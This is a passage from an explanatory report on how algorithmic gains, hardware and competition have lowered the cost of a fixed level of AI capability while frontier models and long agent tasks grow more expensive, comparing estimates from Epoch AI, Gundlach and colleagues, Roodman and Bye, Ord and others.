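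Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest models of each year and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Two changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, or 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale. These were the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between parameters and training text. Everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6. When Gundlach and colleagues extend the calculation to 2025, the move to transformers contributes a factor of 846 and the better balance a factor of nearly ten.

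The 6,930-fold total is about a third of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. Better training text may explain part of the gap, since Gundlach and colleagues did not test its effect. They cite a study that claimed a tenfold gain from one carefully filtered dataset, although most of the common web datasets in that study were within threefold of each other.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and a small error in the exponents would change the 2,700-fold figure a lot. The older data can't resolve this, since Ho and colleagues found that versions of their formula with exponents that changed over time fitted almost as well as those with fixed exponents. But the experiments measured the widening gap between the two architectures directly, and that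 gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms improved by the same factor for everyone.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions was one invention becoming more valuable as training budgets grew about 4.2-fold a year. In the same way, the halving trick's advantage over reading from the top grows as the list gets longer, even if nobody improves the trick. A university group with a small budget gained much less over the decade than a large company did. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A modern model trained on an ever larger budget seems to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer on the same budget stays at about twofold, so someone who already uses transformers would see no yearly progress.

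### Fewer operations per answer

The table uses a hypothetical model to show how savings in inference combine. The model starts with 70 billion parameters and generates 2,000 tokens, mostly reasoning, to answer a question. The table leaves out the computation needed to read the question.

| Change | Parameters used per token | Tokens written | Operations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 billion | 2,000 | 280 trillion |
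| A better-trained model half the size | 35 billion | 2,000 | 140 trillion |
| Using only part of a larger model for each token | 7 billion | 2,000 | 28 trillion |
| Shorter reasoning | 7 billion | 500 | 7 trillion |

The answer now takes a fortieth of the operations, from savings of two-, five- and fourfold.

Developers can get a smaller model of the same quality by training it on far more text than would make the best use of the training budget alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference computation tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. At the low end of the estimate, training an equally good 7-billion-parameter model takes 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations but saves 126 billion operations on every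 token the model later processes. The savings offset the extra training after about 42 trillion tokens. A service with 100 million users reaches that total once each has used 420,000 tokens, while a research group might never reach it.

Distillation also reduces the computation a task needs. A developer has a large model, the teacher, answer many questions, then trains a small model to imitate the answers, including the reasoning steps. The small model learns from worked solutions instead of having to pick up the skill from ordinary text. Epoch AI considers distillation a major reason for falling costs, but thinks heavily distilled models are more brittle and do better on benchmarks than in other work. Models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, however good the teacher.

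Mixture-of-experts models split part of the network into many blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few for each token. This reduces operations per token without making the whole model smaller. The saving is mainly in inference, since Gundlach and colleagues put the gain in training at about twofold or less. The unused experts are still useful because they store knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gave language models 1,400 obscure factual questions and found that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count predicted its score better than the number of parameters used per token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41, where 1 is a perfect fit).

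Skipping operations rarely saves a proportional amount of time. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, 2025) describes a model with 2.4 billion parameters in which 93.5% of the internal signals in certain layers are inactive. The model ran 4.1 times as fast as the ordinary version, but it would have run 15 times as fast if only the remaining 6.5% of signals took any time.

### Savings that don't reduce the number of operations

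For each token a model generates, the chip has to fetch every parameter in use from memory. Fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic, so several important techniques reduce the fetching while leaving the number of operations unchanged or increasing it.

The simplest method is to use lower-precision numbers. Developers usually train models with 16 or more bits (binary digits) per parameter, but many models still work well after rounding to four. A model with 26 billion parameters fills 52 gigabytes at 16 bits and 13 gigabytes, plus some overhead, at four. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists a four-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 26B at 14 gigabytes, small enough for a good laptop.

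Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, keeps the ones before the first it rejects, and supplies the next token itself. If it accepts three guesses, it produces four tokens but fetches its parameters once instead of four times. With the right rule for accepting guesses, the quality of the text doesn't change. The total number of operations goes up, because the small model also has to run and the work on rejected guesses is wasted.

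Attention takes more computation as a text gets longer, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A text of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million comparisons, and one of 100,000 needs about 5 billion. Sparse attention makes only the comparisons most likely to matter. Providers also keep the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache. Without it, the model would have to reprocess all the earlier tokens for each new one, so writing 1,000 tokens would mean processing about 500,000. The cache can fill a chip's memory, so engineers compress it, share parts of it between components of the model, or divide it into small pages that waste less space.

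Outsiders know little about how much computation each of these techniques saves. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues note that companies rarely publish such figures, and that many of the gains appear only when a provider serves many users at once across several chips. They therefore based their estimate of about a threefold gain a year on the prices of open-weight models. That estimate includes more than a fall in the number of operations, because it also counts lower precision and better scheduling as algorithmic progress.

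### Shorter reasoning

Reasoning models can spend thousands of tokens on a hard question, so using fewer saves a lot of computation. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 on a low-effort setting reached roughly the same score with about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell only about threefold, because the newer model's tokens were more expensive.

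The philosopher Toby Ord expects the added cost of long reasoning to last. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ord thinks this training helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which the buyer pays for every time. He estimated from charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning model that getting the benefit of 100 times more inference from reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times more of that training. Epoch AI replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on the axis, and that a later training method improved more than twice as fast with added computation as an earlier one. It agrees that new abilities tend to arrive with long outputs, but expects the cost of any given ability to fall quickly afterwards.

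### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to capture all the improvements that make small models better in one number:

capability density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameters are the number that a standard reference model would need to get the same test scores. To estimate this number, researchers trained a family of small reference models on varying amounts of text and measured how error depended on size. They then used well-known open models to translate error into scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A model's density is its effective parameters divided by its actual parameters, so a model with 2 billion parameters that scores like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

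Among 29 open models, the record density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model four months after Mistral's release. In the later journal version, which covers 51 models up to April 2025, the doubling time is 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the parameters needed for a given score fall 11-fold a year.

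This is much faster than the 2.7-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, but the two results don't contradict each other. The reference models' scores assume one trillion training tokens, so training a small model on ten trillion is enough to raise its density. Such a model needs fewer operations to answer a question but may not need fewer to train. Xiao and colleagues also found that compressing a large model, by distillation or by cutting out parameters, usually lowered its density. That finding predates most distillation from reasoning models, but it suggests that compression isn't the main source of the trend.

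Li tested whether the densing law also holds for factual knowledge. A model can work out the answer to an algebra problem, but it has to store a fact such as the year an obscure museum opened. Experiments suggest that models store only about two to four bits of factual information per parameter. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, accuracy on factual questions at a given model size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law would imply a rise of 1.29 points. Li concludes that facts, unlike skills, don't compress. A small model can look facts up instead, but then it has to process the extra text it finds.

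### The dispute over catch-up

The estimates that show the fastest progress measure how quickly the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls once some model has reached that level. One analysis of models released from 2023 to 2025 combined Epoch AI's estimates of training operations with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, the analyst listed the models that had reached it with fewer training operations than any before them, and fitted a line to the logarithm of those operations over time. The median slope was a 16-fold fall a year. An average that gave more weight to thresholds with better data was a 57-fold fall a year, often rounded to 60.

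| Estimate | What falls | Period | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains that don't depend on scale | Training operations | 2012–2023 | 1.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains at the largest scale | Training operations | 2012–2023 | 2.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training operations | 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Tsinghua University | Parameters | 2023–2025 | 11 |
| Catch-up, median | Training operations | 2023–2025 | 16 |
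| Catch-up, weighted average | Training operations | 2023–2025 | 57 |

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba are an example of such a fall. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about 11 times fewer operations to train, and scored higher. But it is a reasoning model, and it generated about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Running the tests on it probably cost about ten times as much. This higher cost of inference, which the catch-up estimate leaves out, offset part of the saving in training.

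Critics distrust the method mainly because its results vary so widely. Depending on the threshold, its estimates of the yearly fall ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, and including less certain estimates of training operations produced some absurdly large numbers. Ho and other researchers tried much the same approach in a 2025 paper and got results from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. They put the analysis in an appendix because they considered it unreliable.

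One critic suspected that the result depended on a few models that used unusually large amounts of computation. For instance, xAI's Grok 3 used so much that almost any successor looks efficient. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with much less about a week later, and algorithms could not have improved that much in a week. The author reran the numbers without Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic conceded the point.

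Other problems are harder to dismiss, and the author raised several of them. The method follows the model trained with the least computation at each performance level, so it tends to select models whose training computation has been underestimated. Two such errors pushed an early version of the result to about 200-fold. Later models' training data may have included the test questions. Developers may also have trained those models for the kinds of task the index rewards, which hardly anyone did in 2023. Some scores for older models are estimates.

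The author's overall estimate was a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 200-fold. The two sides disagreed less than their argument suggests. The critic forecast a 13-fold fall over the next year for one capability level, and agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up. The evidence supports a rate well above that of Ho and colleagues, but does not show whether it is closer to 10-fold or 60-fold a year. Tadepalli, who needed a rate to judge whether AI systems could speed up AI research without limit, found that the disagreement between efficiency estimates added more uncertainty than all his other inputs combined.

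Developers catching up with the frontier should progress faster than those advancing it. A follower can use the leader's model as a teacher, or have it generate training data, without counting the computation used to train that model in its own total. If the teacher took 10²⁵ operations to train and the student 10²⁴, the student looks ten times as efficient, but training it this way was possible only because the leader had already used 10²⁵ operations on the teacher. The follower also knows that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how to reach it, so it can skip many of the experiments that failed. And it can train a small model for a known set of skills, while the leader has to build a large one without knowing which skills will appear.

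None of this helps much with a capability that no model has yet. Developers also can't always use a rival's best model as a teacher, because the rival can refuse them access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude.

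## The price of a fixed level of AI capability

Better algorithms, cheaper chips and lower margins all reduce the price buyers pay for AI. Several groups have measured how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls. Their results range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because they chose different tests, periods and models.

### From price lists to a yearly rate

A fixed-capability price is the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen benchmark score. To estimate its yearly rate of decline, researchers select each model that reached the score at a lower price than any earlier model that did, then fit a straight line to the natural logarithms of those prices against release date.

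Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks. One was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam of doctoral-level science questions, on which GPT-4 scored 33%. The table shows each model that set a new low price for that score.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
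| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The fitted line for the natural log of price falls by about 3.75 a year, which is a 42.5-fold annual fall in price that Epoch AI reports as 40-fold. Comparing only the first and last prices gives a 312-fold fall in 21 months, or about 26-fold a year. Neither rate describes the series well, because the price fell 115-fold between November 2023 and May 2024 and then hardly changed for seven months. The threshold is also weak, because guessing would score 25% and the scores have a standard error of about three percentage points, so a model slightly worse than GPT-4 could pass by luck.

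Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a coding test, fell most slowly. The price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell fastest, but that estimate is based on four models released within seven months. The price fell 62-fold over those months, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the 900-fold figure comes from extending that trend to a full year. Without the last model, Phi 4, the same method gives about 30-fold a year.

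Two other popular figures date from the same period. The investment firm a16z wrote in November 2024 that costs were falling tenfold every year. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* repeats a figure from Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI's series for GPT-3.5's score on MMLU starts and ends with the same prices and dates, so the Stanford figure probably isn't independent evidence.

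### Pricing the whole test

Epoch AI's study left out reasoning models because they generate so many tokens that their price per token is misleading. Gundlach and colleagues included them by pricing a complete run of each test. They recovered old token prices from archived web pages, then multiplied the cheapest provider's price for each model by the number of tokens the model had used. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (a set of software engineering tasks) and a practice version of the AIME (a US mathematics contest).

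Instead of fitting a separate line for each score, they fitted one equation to all the models on a test:

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

Here logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), with the score as a fraction between 0 and 1. It stretches the scale near the top, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for almost twice as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. β₁ measures how much the price increases with the score at any one time. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of price at a constant score, so a β₂ of −1.67 means that the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

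The main results are for best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The table shows the factor by which the price fell per year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Models included | GPQA Diamond | AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | too few |
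| All models | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |
| All open-weight models | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) | too few |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the top row as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price per year. The intervals are wide even for GPQA Diamond, which has the most data (138 prices for 93 models). For software engineering, the best-value estimate is based on 13 prices, and its interval includes both a price rise and a 32-fold fall.

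Prices fell more slowly when the equation included every model rather than only the best-value ones. This is partly because a later model counts as best value only if it improves on its predecessors in score or price. The best-value rate is right for a buyer who switches whenever something better appears, but it overstates the gain for someone who picks an average model. Some buyers have good reasons to pick a model that isn't on the best-value list, such as its speed or its skill at work the test doesn't cover.

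The single equation also assumes that prices fall at the same rate at every score. To check this, Gundlach and colleagues divided the models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and fitted each band separately. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest, so an average across all scores describes neither well.

They give three reasons why they found prices falling more slowly than Epoch AI did: they measured the cost of running a whole test rather than the price per token, they left out the earliest years of the market, and they had almost ten times as many models per test. Measuring the cost of whole tests probably matters most for reasoning models. Epoch AI checked six trends among the models in its own study and found that the cost of running a test had fallen about as fast as the price per token. The largest gap between the two rates was 200-fold against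 400-fold a year.

The argument about the early years is weaker. When Epoch AI dropped all its data from before January 2024, the median fall rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, so the earliest prices were not falling fastest. But much of the steepest fall for GPT-4's level came in early 2024, and data that start in April would miss part of it. The larger number of models is a convincing reason, because one cheap release such as Phi 4 can dominate a fit to four prices but not a fit to 53.

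### Hardware, competition and algorithms

To isolate the contribution of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues took the rate for best-value open-weight models and removed the part due to cheaper chips.

For chips, they used Rahman's estimate that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year. Their table multiplies each yearly factor by 0.7, as if the cost of a given amount of computation fell by 30%. But a 30% gain in performance per dollar cuts that cost by only 23%, so the table should divide by 1.3. On GPQA Diamond, this gives 4.6/1.3, or 3.5-fold a year, instead of 3.2-fold. The difference is trivial compared with the confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. With Epoch AI's more recent hardware figure of 49% a year, the result would be 3.1-fold, so "about threefold" holds in every case.

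Comparing how fast prices fall for closed and open-weight models gives an estimate of the effect of competition. If closed models get cheaper faster, the difference presumably reflects shrinking profits. The table below uses the published rates for all best-value models instead of a separate rate for closed models, and divides by 1.3 to account for hardware.

| Part of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
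|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.54 | 3.60 |
| Hardware | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.49 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond and half of it on the AIME. The estimated effect of algorithms is similar on the two tests, but the estimated effect of competition is not. The estimates for all models and for open-weight models are also too uncertain to rule out zero effect from competition on either test. More direct evidence of competition comes from models scoring 40 to 60% on GPQA Diamond, where prices of closed models dropped suddenly and those of open-weight models did not. Better technology would probably have made both cheaper.

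The threefold gain also applies only to best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, fell 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper chips alone should have produced. Evidently, many developers of open-weight models either did not aim for the lowest price at a given score or did not achieve it.

### The cost of a correct answer

A model that costs little per attempt can still be a bad buy if most attempts fail. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore divide the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds:

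cost of pass = expected cost of one attempt / probability of a correct answer

Suppose one model costs 2 cents a try and is right a quarter of the time, while another costs 5 cents and is right nine times in ten. On average, a correct answer takes four tries and costs 8 cents with the first model, but costs about 5.6 cents with the second. These averages hold if attempts are independent and recognising the right answer is free.

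A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost of pass, so Erol and colleagues add a human expert as a fallback. They price each problem at the lowest cost of pass among the models or the expert's fee, whichever is lower, and average these prices over all the problems in a test. They estimate the fee from how long a problem takes and how much suitable people are paid. The AIME, for example, allows three hours for 15 questions, or 12 minutes each.

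The fallback gives a starting price to tasks that no machine could do before, which ordinary price series leave out. Suppose an expert would solve each of ten problems for $10. If a model can solve five of them for 10 cents each, the average price is $5.05. If a new model then solves four of the others for 50 cents each, the average drops to $1.25. The average price has fallen to about a quarter of what it was, even though the problems that a machine could already solve got no cheaper.

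Erol and colleagues applied this to ten models released between May 2024 and February 2025. Small models were the cheapest choice for adding two-digit numbers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did it for about $0.00005 a problem, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost 400 times as much. Reasoning models were cheaper on the hard problems of the 2024 AIME. If experts solved the problems a model couldn't, the average cost was $14.01 using GPT-4o and $2.03 using the reasoning model o3-mini. Without the reasoning models, the lowest achievable cost on that test would have been about five times higher. Asking the same model three or four times and taking the most common answer didn't lower the cost on any test.

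Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and every 7.1 months on the AIME. Gundlach and colleagues convert these rates to annual declines of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold and compare them with their own results. The comparison is rough because the halving times apply only to the part of the cost above a floor in the fitted curve, so total cost falls more slowly. Erol and colleagues' averages also include savings from replacing experts, which a fixed-capability price does not.

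Some of the fastest estimated price declines come from coding tests. One analysis from 2025 followed the cost of reaching each level of accuracy on 19 unusual machine-learning programming tasks. GPT-4's level of accuracy cost about 60 cents a task with the original model and 0.14 cents with Llama 3.3 70B. Across all levels, the cost halved about every two months, a 64-fold decline each year. But the estimate depended on how the analyst fitted the trend line. Treating all the scatter as error in the costs gave a halving time of 2.4 months (33-fold a year), and treating it as error in the dates gave 1.7 months (about 145-fold a year). On a second test, of 225 exercises in six programming languages, the range was wider, from 1.0 to 2.4 months.

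### Estimates from 2026

Roodman's 13-fold estimate, from September 2026, covers five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It measures the lowest cost, in dollars per question, of reaching each score. That cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. Roodman and Bye's most striking example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, which fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

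The data start in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the earlier part of Epoch AI's curve is extrapolated from the later trend and outside research. The five-year rate of price decline is therefore less certain than the rate since 2023.

Roodman and Bye also found that the price decline slows over time. When a model first reaches a new level of performance, the price of that level is falling by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to offer a new capability can charge a premium, which competition and better technology then remove. The first model to reach a record score is also usually built to be as capable as possible, with little regard for cost, so the series starts from an unusually high price.

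This pattern explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Epoch AI's 900-fold figure is based on the price of GPT-4o's performance over only the seven months after GPT-4o appeared. The top band in Gundlach and colleagues' data contains recently achieved scores, and the bottom band contains scores that had been cheap for years. The pattern also implies that the price of an ability AI has had for two years should fall roughly fivefold over the next year, rather than 13-fold.

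Other recent estimates differ more widely. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a consultancy's post from August 2026, uses the cost per task measured by the testing company Artificial Analysis to calculate that a given level of performance costs a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. Zhu used 21,024 prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell 2.1-fold a year, or 0.73 on the logarithmic scale. When Zhu instead followed the price of each unchanged model, as statistical agencies do for software, the fall was only about 10% a year, or 0.10 on the same scale. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

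| Estimate | What the price buys | Period | Yearly fall (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | 2021–2025 | 9–900, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A run of a whole test, best-value models | 2024–2025 | 5–12 |
| Analysis of 19 programming tasks | One task at a given accuracy | 2023–2025 | 64 |
| Roodman and Bye | One question at a given score | 2023–2026 | 13 |
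| CatalystNeuro | One task at a given level | 2025–2026 | 30 |
| Zhu | Tokens of a given quality, across the market | 2025–2026 | 2.1 |

Zhu's and Roodman's results can both hold because they describe different buyers. Roodman follows the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu's index draws on the whole market, including many models that are poor value. A company that tests new models every month and switches freely may see prices fall at close to Roodman's rate, while one that stays with its supplier may see almost no fall unless the supplier cuts its prices.

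*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks token prices by class of product rather than by capability. It found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-range models (1.6-fold), with no clear trend for flagships. These declines are much slower than most estimates for a fixed level of capability because an economy model in 2026 can do far more than one in 2023, and Du's tiers don't adjust for that.

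### Cheaper scores and cheaper work

All these estimates except Du's depend on test scores, and a developer can raise a score without making a model more useful. Test questions sometimes leak into training data, and developers also train for the skills that popular tests reward, a practice the Epoch AI report calls "benchmark-maxxing", according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Either can make a small, cheap model score as well as a large one that is better at other tasks.

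Epoch AI acknowledged in February 2026 that its 2025 price series was probably unusually vulnerable to this problem. It estimated that prices were falling overall by very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, but warned that even this might partly reflect how well distilled models do on benchmarks. If these models are less reliable in ordinary use than the models they replace, they are not equivalent substitutes, and the true fall in price is smaller.

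Zhu's check for leaked questions changed the yearly rate by 0.49 on the logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the 0.73 headline figure. If contamination inflated Roodman's estimate by the same amount, the true fall would be about 8-fold a year instead of 13-fold. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies, but the correction would have to be several times larger to remove the trend. The cost of the 19 programming tasks also fell very quickly, and developers had little reason to train for such an obscure test.

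Falling prices may also reflect thinner margins rather than cheaper production. PYMNTS reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. If the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in Roodman and Bye's example includes the 80% cut OpenAI made in July, that cut accounts for a factor of five in the 725-fold fall. Nils Lehr objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall is a subsidy to users.

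A subsidy can explain a low price more easily than a long, steep fall. If sellers went from charging twice their costs to charging half their costs over three years, that change alone would cut prices fourfold. Prices that fell 13-fold a year would fall about 2,200-fold over the same period, so the change in margins would account for less than a fifth of the fall on a logarithmic scale. Over a few months, though, a price war can easily account for most of a fall, which is another reason to distrust rates measured over short periods. Prices could also rise if investors stopped covering losses.

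Unlike benchmarks, most paid work has no answer key. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary pointed out that a business also pays for failed attempts, software to check the output and a person to approve it. If a task takes $1 of AI and $4 of an employee's time to check the result, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI lowers the total from $5 to $4.08. The saving becomes large only if the model also becomes reliable enough to need less checking, and a price series at a constant score can't show whether that has happened.

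## The price of the best AI and total spending on it

The best available AI has become more expensive to use even as any given level of performance has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of running the record-holding model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test. The price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year over the same period.

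Both trends can hold because each new record tends to need much more computation. If inference gets ten times cheaper but the next record needs 100 times as much of it, that record costs ten times as much as the last one. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Buyers' bills also rise when they give AI longer jobs. Mint's *Cutting-edge AI was supposed to get cheaper. It's more expensive than ever* gives rough token counts: 50 to 500 for a simple question, 20,000 to over 100,000 for complex code, and 100,000 to over a million for an agent that works through many steps. At $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs half a cent. If the price drops to $1 per million but the customer now needs a million-token job, that job costs $1, or 200 times as much.

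### How much of the progress came with higher prices

Gundlach and colleagues also asked how fast scores would have risen if buyers had not paid more. They fitted a time trend to the logit of the scores, then refitted it, controlling for the price of running the test. If the trend shrinks with this control, some of the progress was associated with higher spending.

| Test | Best-value models: yearly trend | Same, at constant price | Record-setting models: yearly trend | Same, at constant price |
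|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

A trend of 1.30 would raise a model's score from 50% to 79% in a year, while a trend of 0.68 would raise it only to 66%. About half the progress among best-value models on GPQA Diamond therefore coincided with higher prices, but the share was much smaller in software engineering and mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without directly making it more expensive to run, helped more in those subjects.

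The GPQA Diamond result doesn't hold for the record-setting models, where controlling for price makes no difference. That sample has only seven models, so it is weak evidence against the claim that spending drove the records. It seems safer to say that among models offering good value, those with higher scores usually cost more to run.

The price of the best AI was still rising in September 2026, though more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, against $3.14 for Fable 5, because its reasoning and answers cost more. The total rose 18% despite the 75% cut in the cache rate that made Fable 5.1 much cheaper for Woolf's coding agents. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 at roughly a third of the cost.

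### Ord and Epoch AI on the cost of long tasks

METR, a group that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, and in December 2025 Toby Ord asked whether costs had grown even faster.

He measures hourly cost, which is the cost of running the AI on a task divided by the hours a person would need for it. If time horizons triple in a year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost of the task instead grows tenfold, the hourly cost more than triples, and the best agents become less competitive with people even though they can do longer tasks.

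Ord read hourly costs off a METR chart that showed how each model's time horizon grew with spending. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. At their cheapest, xAI's Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. Costs rose steeply as the models approached their limits, reaching $13 an hour for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 for o3 on tasks of an hour and a half. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that some of the growth in time horizons came from unsustainable increases in spending, and that practical use would fall increasingly behind the record time horizons.

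The chart covers only a few models, and Ord calls the evidence moderate. He also suspected that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high, because they were partly estimates based on an older model. Counting failures would raise the costs, though, since an agent at its time horizon fails half the time. Even if a failed task could succeed on a second try, each success would cost twice as much on average, so o3's $350 would become $700.

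Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that all the models in Ord's analysis were state of the art when they came out, so the analysis doesn't show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards. Its main example is the FrontierMath result described earlier, in which the cost of reaching a given score fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI also gives a hypothetical example in which the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If the cost fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

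Ord's data cover what an ability costs when it first appears, and Epoch AI's cover how that cost changes later, so both can be right. Ord's evidence makes it plausible that the longest tasks an agent can do are expensive at first. Epoch AI's evidence shows that this expense needn't last, but it comes from FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and the cost of long software projects may not fall as fast.

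What matters for a buyer is how long an AI stays more expensive than a person:

years until the costs are equal = ln(AI cost / human cost) / ln(yearly fall in AI cost)

At $350 an hour, o3 would become as cheap as a $120-an-hour engineer in about eight months if its cost fell fivefold a year, and in under six months if it fell tenfold. An AI that starts out 100 times as expensive as a person would take almost three years at the slower rate and two at the faster one. Ord's growing delay is therefore possible only if each new ability starts out more expensive relative to human work than the last. There may be no delay for much shorter tasks, since Grok 4 at its cheapest cost 1/300 as much as the engineer.

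Company budgets give a rougher comparison. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) found that the top 1% of US firms by AI spending per employee paid $7,450 per employee a month, less than half an engineer's typical salary. By October the figure was $10,200, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), though part of the increase comes from Ramp counting more AI vendors. The median firm spent $16.32. These figures show what firms are willing to pay for AI, but not how much human work it did.

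### List prices by class of model

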